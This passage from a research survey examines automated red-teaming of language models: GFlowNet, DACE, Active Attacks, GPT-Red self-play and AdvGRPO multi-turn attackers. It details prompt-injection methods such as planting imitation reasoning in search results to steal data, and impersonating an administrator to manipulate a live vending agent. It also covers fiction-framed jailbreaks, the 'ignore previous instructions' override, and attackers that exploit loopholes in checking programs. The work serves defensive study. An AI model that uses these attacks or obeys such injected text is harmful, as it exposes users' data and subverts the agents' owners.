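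The attacker was GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters. The table shows attack success rates for attackers trained against Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and then tested on models they had not trained against. REINFORCE is a basic on-policy method, and PPO is an on-policy refinement of it. Here the PPO attacker also received a bonus for novel prompts.

| Attacker | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
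|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 90.8% |
| PPO with novelty bonus | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet | 11.6% | 5.2% | 6.2% | 43.6% |
| GFlowNet and retraining on stored successes | 85.2% | 27.4% | 30.0% | 66.6% |

REINFORCE collapsed to nearly identical prompts, which failed completely on nine of the ten other models tested. The GFlowNet attacker's prompts were more varied but usually failed, probably because successes against a safety-trained model were rare. Retraining the attacker on its stored successes raised its success rate against Gemma more than sevenfold. Across different values of β, GFlowNet training alone tended to lose either success or diversity, whereas retraining preserved both. In a separate run against Llama 2, retraining took about two hours, after nearly 42 hours of GFlowNet training.

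This is the best evidence that an attacker can benefit from its own past attempts. However, it comes from the second stage, which trains only on stored prompts and so is closer to imitation than to replaying old attempts alongside new ones. The main experiments include no comparison of GFlowNet training with and without the replay pool. Yun and colleagues state that replay substantially improves the range of attacks a GFlowNet finds, but their main experiments do not include that comparison either.

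The first stage mattered because it supplied the successful attacks, and replaying them cannot add variety that the attacker never discovered. When Lee and colleagues used PPO with the novelty bonus to collect prompts for retraining, they found none that worked against Llama 2, while the GFlowNet found 9,021.

An attacker can also use past attempts without changing its weights. In a 2024 method called in-context experience replay, a language model attacking image generators received earlier successful prompts as examples for writing new ones. This is an early use of replay in red teaming, though it is closer to EvoSafety's search of a memory bank than to replay in training.

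### Why GFlowNet attackers can still collapse

*Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the remaining collapse to Z, which the attacker has to estimate because there are far too many possible prompts to sum over. If the estimate is too high, the loss treats every sampled prompt as too likely, even when the prompts have the right probabilities relative to one another. The updates then vary widely, and the attacker can settle on a narrow group of high-reward attacks.

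Their solution is to compare two prompts at a time:

L(x₁, x₂) = [ log(π(x₁) / π(x₂)) − log(R(x₁) / R(x₂)) ]²

Z, the total reward, would appear in the probabilities of both prompts in a pair, so it cancels out. If one prompt has twice the reward of another, the attacker should write it twice as often, whatever the total is. The loss is zero for every pair only when the attacker's distribution matches the target of trajectory balance.

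Noisy rewards were another problem. The same attack can draw different responses, and judges sometimes give gibberish a moderate score for harm. Kwon and colleagues ignored pairs with nearly equal rewards, since the difference may be chance. They also replaced Lee and colleagues' preference for natural wording with a fluency filter, which gives a prompt no reward if its least likely pieces of text are too improbable.

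To measure diversity, they grouped similar successful attacks and counted the groups, which they call unique attacks. Out of 1,024 attempts, the original GFlowNet produced about 18 unique attacks and the new version 134, with success rates of 94% and 93%. A separate comparison shows the contribution of each change:

| Loss | Treatment of unnatural text | Unique attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance | Original preference for likely text | 14 |
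| Pairwise | Original preference for likely text | 20 |
| Trajectory balance | Fluency filter | 67 |
| Pairwise | Fluency filter | 108 |
| Pairwise, ignoring small differences | Fluency filter | 121 |

The fluency filter made the largest difference, because the older rule had kept the attacker too close to its original style. Removing Z also helped, but this benefit did not depend on the pairwise comparison. Replacing Z with the average of each batch gave 106 unique attacks, and replacing it with the median gave 110.

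A replay pool evidently does not make an attacker diverse unless the rest of the training does too. Both GFlowNet versions had a pool, so replay did not cause the improvement. The new version's pool held up to 1,000 attacks, accepted only fairly dissimilar ones, and supplied a third of each batch. Other methods with a pool did badly. An attacker trained with DPO found about five unique attacks, but it succeeded only about five times in total, so its problem was a lack of successes rather than repetition. PPO found four unique attacks when it was rewarded for attacks that differed from those in the pool, and three without that reward.

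### Clearing the attacker's memory

Yun and colleagues took the opposite approach to long-term replay. Their system, Active Attacks, has two stores, a temporary replay pool for the attacker and a permanent archive of successful prompts. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The attacker trains against the current defender with trajectory balance and its replay pool, and successful prompts go into the archive.
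2. The defender writes refusals to the archived prompts and trains to imitate them.
3. The attacker returns to its original weights, and training empties its replay pool.
4. The next round begins against the updated defender.

After five rounds, a new attacker learns to imitate the successful prompts from every round. Yun and colleagues then train the final defender on a mixture of prompts from all five rounds, so that it does not depend too heavily on the order in which the attacks appeared.

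Updating the defender pushes the attacker towards new attacks for the reason Jaques gives for self-play, although here the defender changes only between rounds. GPT-Red instead varies the attacker's opponents by using many defenders. Resetting the attacker stops it from carrying habits from one round into the next. Emptying the pool also discards rewards that became wrong when the defender changed.

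Yun and colleagues compared Active Attacks with an ordinary GFlowNet that had the same number of attempts against a fixed defender. For each method, they took 1,024 attack prompts, trained a defender to refuse them and attacked it with prompts from the other method. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the defender trained on GFlowNet prompts, while GFlowNet attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against the defender trained on Active Attacks prompts.

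The paper describes this as a more than 400-fold improvement, but the ratio is unreliable. The 0.07% rate is about two successes in three runs of 1,024 attacks each, and the 31.28% rate has a standard deviation of 25.5 percentage points across the runs. The advantage was still very large when averaged over all four models in the experiment, with rates of 28.1% and 0.2%.

The table compares the two kinds of defender more broadly, on the same four models, by the share of attacks each blocked. The average also includes attacks from two simpler methods, and nearly all of those attacks failed even before the defenders were trained.

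| Defender trained on | REINFORCE attacks | PPO attacks | GFlowNet attacks | Active Attacks | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet prompts | 93.39% | 83.56% | 97.89% | 71.86% | 91.00% |
| Active Attacks prompts | 100.00% | 99.28% | 99.76% | 99.56% | 99.71% |

Part of the difference between 99.71% and 91.00% arises because the test includes Active Attacks prompts. Without either method's own prompts, the averages are 99.7% and 94.1%.

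Some of the apparent variety may also be false alarms by the judge. One of Yun and colleagues' examples of successful attacks in different categories is a question about the standard treatment for tetanus, which the judge classed as harmful specialised advice. A defender trained to refuse such questions would score well in this test but become less useful. The researchers found little change on six tests of general ability, but those tests do not measure how often a model refuses harmless questions.

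In the Active Attacks ablations, a larger attacker succeeded more often (96.8% against 87.4%), but its attacks were less diverse, with an average cosine distance of 0.65 instead of 0.78. With a different judge, Active Attacks still had a higher cosine distance than the ordinary GFlowNet (0.53 against 0.47). Adding the rounds to REINFORCE and PPO also produced stronger attackers. Diversity increased over about five rounds, then levelled off. The extra defender training added less than 6% to the running time.

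These ablations show that an attacker can find varied attacks without carrying its replay pool from one round to the next. They do not separate the effects of updating the defender, resetting the attacker and emptying its pool, so they cannot show whether discarding old attempts helped the attacker. The archive served a different purpose, which was to preserve discoveries that the reset would otherwise have erased.

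### A reward for neglected strategies

DACE's attacker does not train on old attacks, but the pool still influences its reward. For each new attack, the attacker names one of the 120 cells in the grid. The coverage reward depends on how much the attack would increase the entropy of the cells already in the pool:

coverage reward = max(0, increase in entropy / largest increase any cell could give)

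In a grid with only four cells, containing 6, 3, 1 and 0 attacks, one more attack would earn:

| Attacks already in the cell | Coverage reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0 |

Dividing the increase in entropy by the largest possible increase keeps the reward useful as the pool grows. With thousands of stored attacks, one more barely changes the entropy, so the undivided reward would be close to zero. The attacker receives the full coverage reward if its attack succeeds and half if it fails.

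Rewording a familiar strategy earns no extra coverage, but the attacker could cheat by labelling a common kind of attack as a rare one. To check for this, the researchers had a separate classifier label 4,000 attacks at each of three points in training. Its labels matched the attacker's on both category and style for 94% to 96% of the attacks. The mismatched attacks did not earn more coverage reward on average, so mislabelling does not appear to explain the results.

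*DACE* compares its attacker with MAGIC's, which has neither the grid nor a pool. During the last 15 steps of training, DACE's attacks covered 88.33% of the grid and MAGIC's 45.83%. Their entropies were almost equal, however, at 3.457 and 3.382. Raising *e* to the power of these entropies gives the effective number of cells, as in the earlier comparison of tactics:

| Measure | MAGIC, last 15 steps | DACE, last 15 steps | DACE, final pool |
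|---|---|---|---|
| Cells covered, out of 120 | 55 | 106 | 120 |
| Effective number of cells | 29 | 32 | 74 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.500 | 0.434 | 0.348 |
| Average cosine similarity | 0.331 | 0.326 | 0.276 |

DACE's attacker tried nearly twice as many strategies as MAGIC's, but its attacks were almost as concentrated, so it must have used many of the additional strategies only rarely. Its attacks were also about as similar to one another in meaning as MAGIC's were. The headline coverage figures therefore exaggerate the difference between the two attackers at the end of training.

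The labelling method may widen the gap further. MAGIC's attacker never names a cell, so a classifier assigned its attacks to cells afterwards and left out those that fitted none. Leaving attacks out can only reduce coverage, and attacks written without the grid are more likely to fall outside it. *DACE*, however, describes the labelling method as understating its own lead.

The final pool was much more varied than the attacker's latest output: its effective number of cells was 74, compared with 32. The pool contained successful attacks from the whole of training, including strategies that the attacker rarely used by the end. A defender that trains on the pool therefore faces a wider mix of attacks than one that trains only against the current attacker.

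### Do varied attacks work on other models?

An attacker that has learned only one defender's quirks should do poorly against others. *DACE* tests this with 600 harmful requests and four models that neither attacker had trained against: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. GPT-4o judged the responses. The attackers received instructions without the grid, so DACE's had no help from it during the test. The average attack success rates were:

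| Attacker | Reinforcement learning only | Full training, step 150 | Full training, step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 47.33% | 43.88% | 14.33% |
| DACE | 52.67% | 63.46% | 67.71% |

Between steps 150 and 300 of full training, MAGIC's attacker fell from 44% to 14%, while DACE's rose from 63% to 68%. The figures in the table's first column, 47% for MAGIC and 53% for DACE, come from separate versions that skipped the initial lessons in rewriting prompts, so they don't show an earlier stage of the same training.

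By step 300, MAGIC's attacker was worse than an untrained one, whose success rate averaged 33.46%. Its success rate against its own defender also fell, from 7.67% to 3.83%, so it had not simply specialised in that defender. A more likely explanation is that nearly all its attacks failed, which leaves GRPO with little to learn from. DACE's coverage reward still differs between failed attacks from common and neglected cells, so it may have kept the attacker learning as well as making its attacks more varied.

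The grid itself did not make the attacks stronger. When the researchers included it in an untrained attacker's instructions, the success rate changed by at most 1.7 percentage points on any of the four models. All the transfer results come from single training runs, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 14% and 68% is far too large to dismiss for that reason.

### How much of the variety comes from replay?

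Safety Self-Play does not show whether replay makes the attacks more diverse. Wang and colleagues report highly diverse attacks but give no diversity score for a version without replay. Their attacker also replays only goals, which could keep neglected subjects in training but does not show it any earlier wording or strategy.

*DACE* does make the comparison. An appendix measures the variety of attacks in 4,000-attack samples taken during training, with the replay pool or the coverage reward switched off:

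| Version | Coverage, step 100 | Effective cells, step 100 | Coverage, step 300 | Effective cells, step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DACE | 89.2% | 57 | 100% | 75 |
| Without replay | 75.0% | 42 | 99.1% | 70 |
| Without the coverage reward | 34.5% | 13 | 34.7% | 12 |

By the end of training, removing replay had barely changed coverage and had only slightly changed the effective number of cells. Removing the coverage reward left the attacks concentrated in about a third of the grid, even though the defender was still training on old attacks. The coverage reward therefore accounts for nearly all of the variety in DACE's attacks, as measured by the grid that the reward was designed to fill.

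Replay may have helped the attacker vary its attacks sooner, since coverage at step 100 was 14 percentage points higher with it. Plausibly, a defender that keeps practising against old attacks leaves the attacker less to gain from repeating them. But each version was trained only once, so the early gap could be chance. The transfer comparison has no version without replay, so it cannot show whether replay contributed to the attacker's 68% success rate on other models.

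## Does self-play make the attacks more sophisticated?

Self-play has produced attackers that improve against both old and new defenders. OpenAI's GPT-Red, for example, found successful prompt injections in many more scenarios than the model it started from. But self-play accounts for only part of this skill. GPT-Red also started from a strong model, could test its attacks before choosing one, and received a very large amount of training. Other attackers learned to plan over several turns of conversation without facing a defender that was learning.

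### What counts as sophisticated

Researchers judge an attacker's sophistication mostly by what it can achieve, because a long, intricate prompt is not sophisticated if a crude one would have worked. They test the attacker against defenders that stop ordinary attacks and against defenders that are new to it, give it tasks that need several steps, and compare it with skilled people.

Success against a strong defender is especially informative. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in late 2025 in which people attacked 13 leading models. The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest target, worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. The 276 attacks that had beaten a Qwen model worked on Opus 0% of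 the time. Contestants could adapt an attack from one model to another, which may have inflated the transfer rates, but the two directions differ greatly.

### The rules for GPT-Red

GPT-Red mainly writes prompt injections, with some training on jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues built most of its training tasks from ordinary tasks in which a defender searches the web, reads email, writes code or operates a computer for a user. The attacker changes something the defender will read. Its goal might be to steal simulated private data, run untrusted code or delete files. In some tasks the attack has to be an image, and GPT-Red used an image generator to produce a realistic coffee-shop receipt containing a fraudulent web address.

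The attacker can alter one tool response, such as a single search result, or a limited set of ordinary files. It cannot alter privileged files, such as a user's standing instructions to the agent. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original version of whatever it is replacing, and it can query the defender a limited number of times. Sometimes it also sees everything the defender did after reading the attack, and often the probabilities the defender gave to each piece of text. The limits on what the attacker can change are realistic, but few outsiders would know this much about someone else's agent.

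### The seven-step training loop

Each round of self-play has seven steps:

1. Training selects a task, with its conversation and files, and one of several defenders.
2. It chooses where the attack will go and what the attack should achieve, and gives the attacker the permitted information.
3. The attacker tries out attacks on the defender and submits a final one. Training discards the defender's responses to the trial attacks.
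4. Automatic checks decide whether the final attack is valid. An invalid attack earns a reward of 0.
5. Training inserts the attack into the defender's task, and the defender continues from that point.
6. The attacker earns a reward if its attack achieves the goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

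Each update used new attempts, and the loop had no replay pool of GPT-Red's old attacks. Variety came from the defenders, which included past models up to GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best at the time, so GPT-Red kept attacking older models.

Without the validity check, an attacker could earn rewards by changing parts of the task that no real outsider controls. Programs and language-model judges reject attacks that break the rules, for example by using the wrong format for a tool response. In jailbreak tasks, they also reject prompts that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for a translation, since the answer would give the user nothing new.

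The checks did not close every loophole. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers often exploited ambiguous rules. In one case, the defender had instructions never to output symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the checking program would count as a violation. The attack is clever, but it exploits a flaw in the checking program and reveals little about the defender's weaknesses.

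### Testing an attack before submitting it

GPT-Red can write files, run programs and call a tool that sends a trial attack to the defender. The tool returns the defender's response and feedback from judges. GPT-Red can then edit the attack and try again, much as a human red-teamer would.

In one example, GPT-Red wrote a program that sent five versions of an attack to the defender five times each. Four versions worked every time and the fifth worked only once, so GPT-Red submitted one of the reliable ones. In another, it found a secret four-digit PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible numbers. If each answer halves the possibilities, 14 questions are enough to find any of the 10,000 combinations. Each prompt in such a search can be simple, even though the plan connecting them is sophisticated.

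Wallace and colleagues tested the value of this feedback separately from training. They had a fixed model without the usual training to refuse attack a GPT-5-series defender, either through the query tool or with independent attempts. For the same number of queries, the attacker succeeded on more tasks when it could use earlier replies, and this advantage grew with the number of queries. Query access therefore makes an attacker stronger even without self-play.

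### From crude commands to imitation reasoning

Early in training, GPT-Red mostly told the defender to ignore its previous instructions. Later it learned to write text that imitated the defender's reasoning. In one simulated case, it placed this text in a search result, along with a made-up policy that required the defender to send private data to an outside address. The defender treated the planted reasoning as its own and ran the command.

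This kind of attack works because it is difficult to track where an instruction came from. Imitation reasoning can look like a conclusion the defender has already reached, which makes it harder to recognise as a new command than a crude override. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red: Unlocking Self-Improvement for Robustness* (2026), a direct version of the attack found by an early GPT-Red succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1.

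Wallace and colleagues call the attack novel but acknowledge that other researchers found it at about the same time. People had also used fake reasoning in the 2025 competition, where Dziemian and colleagues counted 13,878 attempts that included it. These attempts succeeded 4.3% of the time, the highest rate of any strategy, although several others reached about 4%. So self-play rediscovered a strategy that people were already using, and may have developed it further.

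The shift from simple to complex attacks is also a qualitative finding. Wallace and colleagues noticed it by reading attacks from different stages of training and don't report how common each kind was at each stage. Imitation reasoning may have been easier for GPT-Red because the model started from GPT-5.5 and many of its opponents came from the same family of models.

### Comparison with people and GPT-5.5

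The 2025 competition provided a test on unfamiliar tasks. Its 464 entrants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack had to cause a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. Wallace and colleagues recreated the scenarios internally, removed the human-written attacks and had GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red write new ones against GPT-5.1. The percentages in the table come from OpenAI's announcement.

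| Attacker | Trained as an attacker? | Attacks written with the query tool? | Result against GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 13% of scenarios |
| GPT-5.5, one attempt | No | No | About the same as people |
| GPT-5.5 | No | Yes | Clearly better than people |
| GPT-Red | Yes | Yes | 84% of scenarios |

The table helps separate the sources of GPT-Red's skill. A strong general model matched the human result with no training as an attacker and no feedback from the defender. The query tool made the same model considerably better, and training improved it further. GPT-Red also beat GPT-5.5 when both had made the same number of queries, so its advantage did not come only from using the tool more often.

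Some of the improvement from training may simply come from a greater willingness to attack. Kang and colleagues found that models often refuse to write attacks, and Wallace and colleagues don't report how often GPT-5.5 refused.

The 13% figure for human attackers is hard to reconcile with the competition's results. Dziemian and colleagues report that people succeeded in 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model, and eventually broke even the most resistant model in 35% of the scenarios. The result for GPT-5.1 should therefore be below 13% if it counts attempts, and well above that if it counts scenarios that anyone broke. The internal copy may have used different scenarios or a different calculation. If the 13% is an average over individual human attacks, comparing it with the final attack that GPT-Red chose after many trials exaggerates the gap.

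The conditions also differed. Contestants could test attacks before submitting them, as GPT-Red could, but they divided their effort among 13 models whose names the organisers had hidden. The contest included GPT-5.1 only in the second main wave. Some human attacks were also very general. One template, which presented the task as a simulation with a fake control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

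### The vending machine and the data-theft tasks

A more realistic test involved Vendy, an AI agent made by Andon Labs that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy talked to customers in Slack, set prices and ordered stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and access to a close simulation of it, where it could practise and observe the agent's actions. It had three goals: to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to have Vendy order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

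After practising in the simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three goals against the live agent by using false information to make its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. Impersonating an authority is an old trick, which contestants had used in more than 111,000 attempts in the 2025 competition. It is more impressive that GPT-Red found a version that worked both in the simulation and on the real system. But no other attacker took the same test, so we can't tell whether GPT-5.5 could have done as well with the same practice.

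Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 on ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini. Each attacker could choose which task to attack next, return to earlier ones and apply what it had learned from one task to another. Over three runs each, the two made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones. GPT-Red also needed less text to succeed.

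Both attackers had the same tools, so the difference is good evidence that training improved GPT-Red's ability to keep working on a hard problem. Ten tasks are too few to measure the improvement precisely. The result also reflects all of GPT-Red's training, including its wide range of tasks, and not only the effect of facing opponents that were learning.

### What a learning defender adds

To study self-play more directly, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a smaller GPT-5-series defender on tasks where the attacker tries to make the defender break higher-priority instructions. The attacker's success rate repeatedly rose when the attacker found a new strategy, then fell as the defender learned to stop that strategy.

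This pattern could also appear if the attacker were forgetting old strategies as it learned new ones. To check, the researchers built a cross-play table, which compares attackers and defenders from different stages of training. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender. This suggests that the attacker was gaining general skill, at least against defenders from the same training run.

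Wallace and colleagues also trained attackers against defenders that weren't learning. They report that these attackers did well mainly against the defender they had trained with, did worse against others and were more likely to collapse into a few strategies. They give no figures for this comparison, though it matters most for judging the value of self-play. They also show that defenders became more robust when they trained against a self-play attacker than against a fixed attacker with the query tool. This suggests that training the attacker helps, but it doesn't show whether the attacker's opponent needs to learn too.

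Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, published figures for a similar comparison. The attacker was a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, and the defender was Microsoft's much smaller Phi-4-mini. One attacker faced a fixed defender and the other a defender that learned after every two attacker updates. Tava then tested both attackers against the original defender. Diversity here is the average difference in meaning between attacks on the same goal, as a percentage of the untrained attacker's diversity:

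| Measure | Learning defender, update 12 | Fixed defender, update 12 | Learning defender, update 24 | Fixed defender, update 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 50.0% | 61.1% | 83.7% | 67.3% |
| Diversity retained | 89% | 50% | 55% | 52% |

The test favoured the attacker trained against the fixed defender, because the original defender was its only training opponent. That attacker was ahead halfway through, but the one trained against a changing defender was clearly stronger by the end. The changing defender may have stopped it from settling too early on a strategy that worked only moderately well.

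Chance could also explain the result, since Tava ran each version only once. The two runs diverged before the first defender update, while their settings were still identical. The attacker facing the fixed defender also had an extremely large update near the start, which may have harmed it.

A learning defender delayed attack collapse in this experiment but did not prevent it. By the end, one four-word opening accounted for more than 80% of the training attacks in both runs. This may be partly because the defender learned too slowly. New attacks that resembled earlier successes worked about 13 percentage points more often than others. This advantage did not shrink after the defender's updates, so the attacker may have been under little pressure to change its approach.

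The steady progress in OpenAI's cross-play table is not universal either. *FORK* (2026) trained an attacker and an AI agent's guardrail in turns. After four attacker updates, the latest attacker was the strongest against only the newest of the five guardrail versions. The third attacker was the strongest against the three oldest, and the second against the remaining one. *FORK*'s table covers only 65 training cases, so small differences in rank could be noise. Still, it suggests developers should keep several saved attackers for testing and not assume the latest is the best.

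### Why many defenders helped

In early experiments with one defender, Wallace and colleagues found that self-play often collapsed into a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders reduced the problem, especially when the defenders resisted different kinds of attack. No single strategy could then beat them all, so the attacker had to probe each defender for its weaknesses.

The researchers trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed defenders and retested the attacks it found for each one against the other eight. Many failed, which the researchers take as evidence that the attacker had learned to tailor its attacks to each defender. But some of these failures may be due to chance, because Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks often failed when rerun against the same model.

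Failure to transfer normally counts against an attacker, as it did in the comparison between DACE and MAGIC, but GPT-Red can query a new defender and write a new attack for it. Its skill can therefore be general even if each attack is specialised. When Wallace and colleagues took attacks from GPT-Red's training and reused them on GPT versions it had not trained against, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models.

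The nine defenders were fixed, so this tailoring did not require opponents that learn. A varied group of opponents may provide some of the benefit usually credited to self-play. Wallace and colleagues did not compare many fixed defenders with many learning ones, and they judged the overall variety of GPT-Red's attacks by reading them, without a numerical measure.

### Learning to attack over several turns

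AdvGRPO, a system Bullwinkel and colleagues developed at Microsoft, makes the attacker's task harder in stages. The attacker first learns to write a single prompt, then to hold a conversation, reading each reply before choosing its next message. In a separate stage, the attacker and defender train together.

During the conversation stage, the attacker earns a reward after every turn, so training can identify which message made progress. The judge gives the defender's reply three scores from 0 to 10, for how well it matches the attacker's goal, how harmful it is and how detailed it is. The reward for the reply is

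goal match × (harm + detail) / 200

A refusal earns almost no reward because it does not match the goal. However, a fully relevant and detailed reply that contains nothing harmful still earns 0.5, so the attacker can get half the maximum reward without a real jailbreak.

The final tests used a separate classifier, which reduces this concern. The table shows success rates against GPT-4.1 on harmful requests from HarmBench, before and after training:

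| Attacker | One prompt, untrained | One prompt, trained | Conversation, untrained | Conversation, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.0% | 69.5% | 37.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33.0% | 79.5% | 60.0% | 91.0% |

Without any training, conversation raised the larger attacker's success rate from 33% to 60%. Training then added another 31 percentage points. The smaller attacker gained much less from conversation until it was trained, perhaps because it was worse at using the defender's replies.

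Removing a model's refusals was not enough to make it a good attacker. A version of Qwen2.5-14B without its safety training succeeded on 25.5% of the requests with one prompt and 55% in conversation, slightly less than the ordinary version. But refusals can still limit an attacker's success. The success rate of a Qwen model that reasons before answering rose from 0.5% to 71% after training with single prompts, partly because its reasoning had at first led it to refuse to attack.

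The larger attacker's conversations also worked on three models it had not trained against, with success rates of 82% to 93%. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared it with SEMA, an earlier attacker that plans all its messages in advance. AdvGRPO did better on all three models with requests from HarmBench, while SEMA did better on two of the three with requests from AdvBench, which both attackers trained on. Reacting to the defender may therefore be most useful when the request is unfamiliar.

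None of these results required self-play. GPT-4.1 stayed fixed, and the attackers became better at planning because they could interact with it and receive a reward at each step. In the joint-training experiments, the attackers wrote only single prompts, so Bullwinkel and colleagues do not show whether a learning defender would have improved the attackers' conversations.

The staged training did seem to help the defender. When the attacker started joint training without its earlier practice, WildJailbreak attacks on the finished defender succeeded 32.1% of the time on average, compared with 21.8% for the full method. The three runs without the practice varied so widely that the size of the benefit is uncertain.

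AdvGRPO's attacks were effective but repetitive. Even when writing single prompts, the attacker almost always presented the request as research for a thriller or crime novel. A bonus for less predictable wording lowered the success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%. It produced some new settings, such as documentaries and training courses, but the attacker still hid harmful requests inside a fictional or professional setting.

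### How much did computing power contribute?

AdvGRPO's attackers trained on four graphics processors. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as it had used for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models, and Wallace and colleagues call GPT-Red's training the largest documented safety training run. AdvGRPO's attackers and GPT-Red had different targets and goals, so comparing their success rates does not show the effect of the extra computing power.

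OpenAI had already described a reinforcement-learning attacker for its browser agent in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). Over the following months, it trained a series of stronger attackers with increasing computing power, leading up to GPT-Red. The training tasks and methods also changed, so the improvement cannot be credited to computing power alone.

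Wallace and colleagues' comparison with GPT-5.5 shows that the complete training method produced a much better attacker, but not how much of the improvement depended on the defenders learning too. To measure that, OpenAI would need to train another copy of GPT-5.5 on the same tasks, with the same tools, computing power and variety of defenders, but keep every defender fixed. It would then test that copy and GPT-Red against new defenders, allowing each the same number of queries. Wallace and colleagues report no such experiment at GPT-Red's scale.

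## Do defenders overfit to the most recent attacker?

Defenders that train only on new attacks sometimes lose their resistance to old ones. In the clearest case, a version of DACE without its replay pool produced a final defender that was weaker against early attacks than against recent ones. AgentSafeEvo, a system for AI agents, also has no replay pool, but its defenders kept improving against old attackers. Few studies have measured forgetting directly. Flat reward curves can suggest forgetting where there is none, and DACE's forgetting statistic can miss real forgetting.

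### How a defender can go round in circles

Suppose an attacker knows only two styles, role-play and false authority, and uses whichever works better. The defender trains only on the attacks it is currently facing. The success rates after each round might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Round | Attacks used in training | Success of role-play | Success of false authority |
|---|---|---|---|
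| Before training | – | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | Role-play | 10% | 80% |
| 2 | False authority | 70% | 10% |
| 3 | Role-play | 10% | 70% |

In round 2, the updates that teach the defender to resist false authority also disrupt the weights that had let it resist role-play. The batch contains no role-play attacks, so training doesn't restore that resistance. The attacker then returns to role-play and the cycle starts again. Because the current attack's success rate is down to 10% at the end of every round, the defender appears to succeed each time in the training records.

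A few role-play attacks in each batch might be enough to keep the defender from forgetting how to handle them. Cycling is therefore more likely when the attacker has collapsed to one style at a time. *DACE* argues that attack collapse and forgetting reinforce each other, because a narrow attacker trains a narrow defender, which then lets the attacker return to styles it had given up.

The alternating schedule that Wen and colleagues use in MAGIC risks overfitting the defender to the most recent attacker. With the settings listed in *DACE*, each phase lasts 15 steps of 64 prompts, so the defender trains on 960 prompts before the attacker changes.

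### When no fixed strategy can win

In some games, players cycle through strategies however well they learn. In rock-paper-scissors, every move loses to another, so players who always counter each other's last move will cycle through all three forever. The best strategy is to choose at random, playing each move a third of the time.

The two-style game is different because a single defender could block both styles. Under the rules, it can gain one defence without giving up the other, so the cycle comes from how it learns. Training one defender on both styles at once would test this. If it learned to block both without refusing more harmless requests, the earlier losses would have been due to avoidable forgetting.

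A weak defender can turn the second kind of game into the first. Suppose it cannot tell harmful requests set in fiction from harmless ones, so it must either answer them all or refuse them all. An attacker that gains from both harmful answers and needless refusals could exploit either policy, by sending harmful requests to a defender that answers and harmless ones to a defender that refuses. Replaying old attacks would not solve this problem, because the defender first needs to learn to distinguish the two kinds of request. The CHASE defender had this difficulty in practice and refused most harmless questions set in games or fiction.

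Self-RedTeam and MAGIC limit the attacker's options by drawing half their seeds from harmless requests, so it cannot choose to send only one kind.

### Fictitious play

In 1951, the mathematician George Brown proposed fictitious play as a remedy for cycling. Each player assumes the opponent will keep choosing moves in the same proportions as in the past, and plays the best reply to that mixture.

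If an opponent has played rock five times, paper three times and scissors twice, paper would have won five of those games and lost two. Rock would have won two and lost three, and scissors would have won three and lost five. The player therefore chooses paper, even if the opponent's last move was scissors. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in two-player zero-sum games with a finite number of moves, the proportions in which the players use each move approach an equilibrium, although the players may keep switching moves.

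In the two-style example, a defender that trained against the whole history after round 2 would face role-play and false authority equally often, so blocking only the latest style would no longer be its best reply.

Robinson's result doesn't guarantee that a language model will become safe. It applies to each player's average play over time, but a developer releases one final model. It also assumes an exact best reply at every turn, which a few training updates only roughly approximate.

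### Training against every earlier attacker

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to web agents. Its system, ARLAS, gives an agent an ordinary web task and some made-up private data, such as a password. At each step the attacker adds a prompt injection to the web page, and it wins if the agent leaks any of the data.

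ARLAS saves a copy of the attacker at every iteration. In each new game, the defender faces one of the saved attackers, chosen uniformly at random. The attacker trains only against the latest defender, so it cannot earn rewards for attacks that work only on older defenders.

Equal chances at each iteration do not give the attackers equal time overall. The first attacker is the only opponent in iteration 1, gets half the games in iteration 2, a third in iteration 3, and so on. After 15 iterations it has had

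1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/15 ≈ 3.3

iterations' worth of games. An attacker added in iteration 15 has had 1/15 of an iteration, about 50 times less. The schedule protects old defences but gives the defender little practice against the newest attacks, which is the reverse of overfitting to the latest attacker.

The cross-play table for a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters gives the share of unseen web tasks in which the agent leaked data. Both models first learned by imitating successful examples from larger models, then began reinforcement learning:

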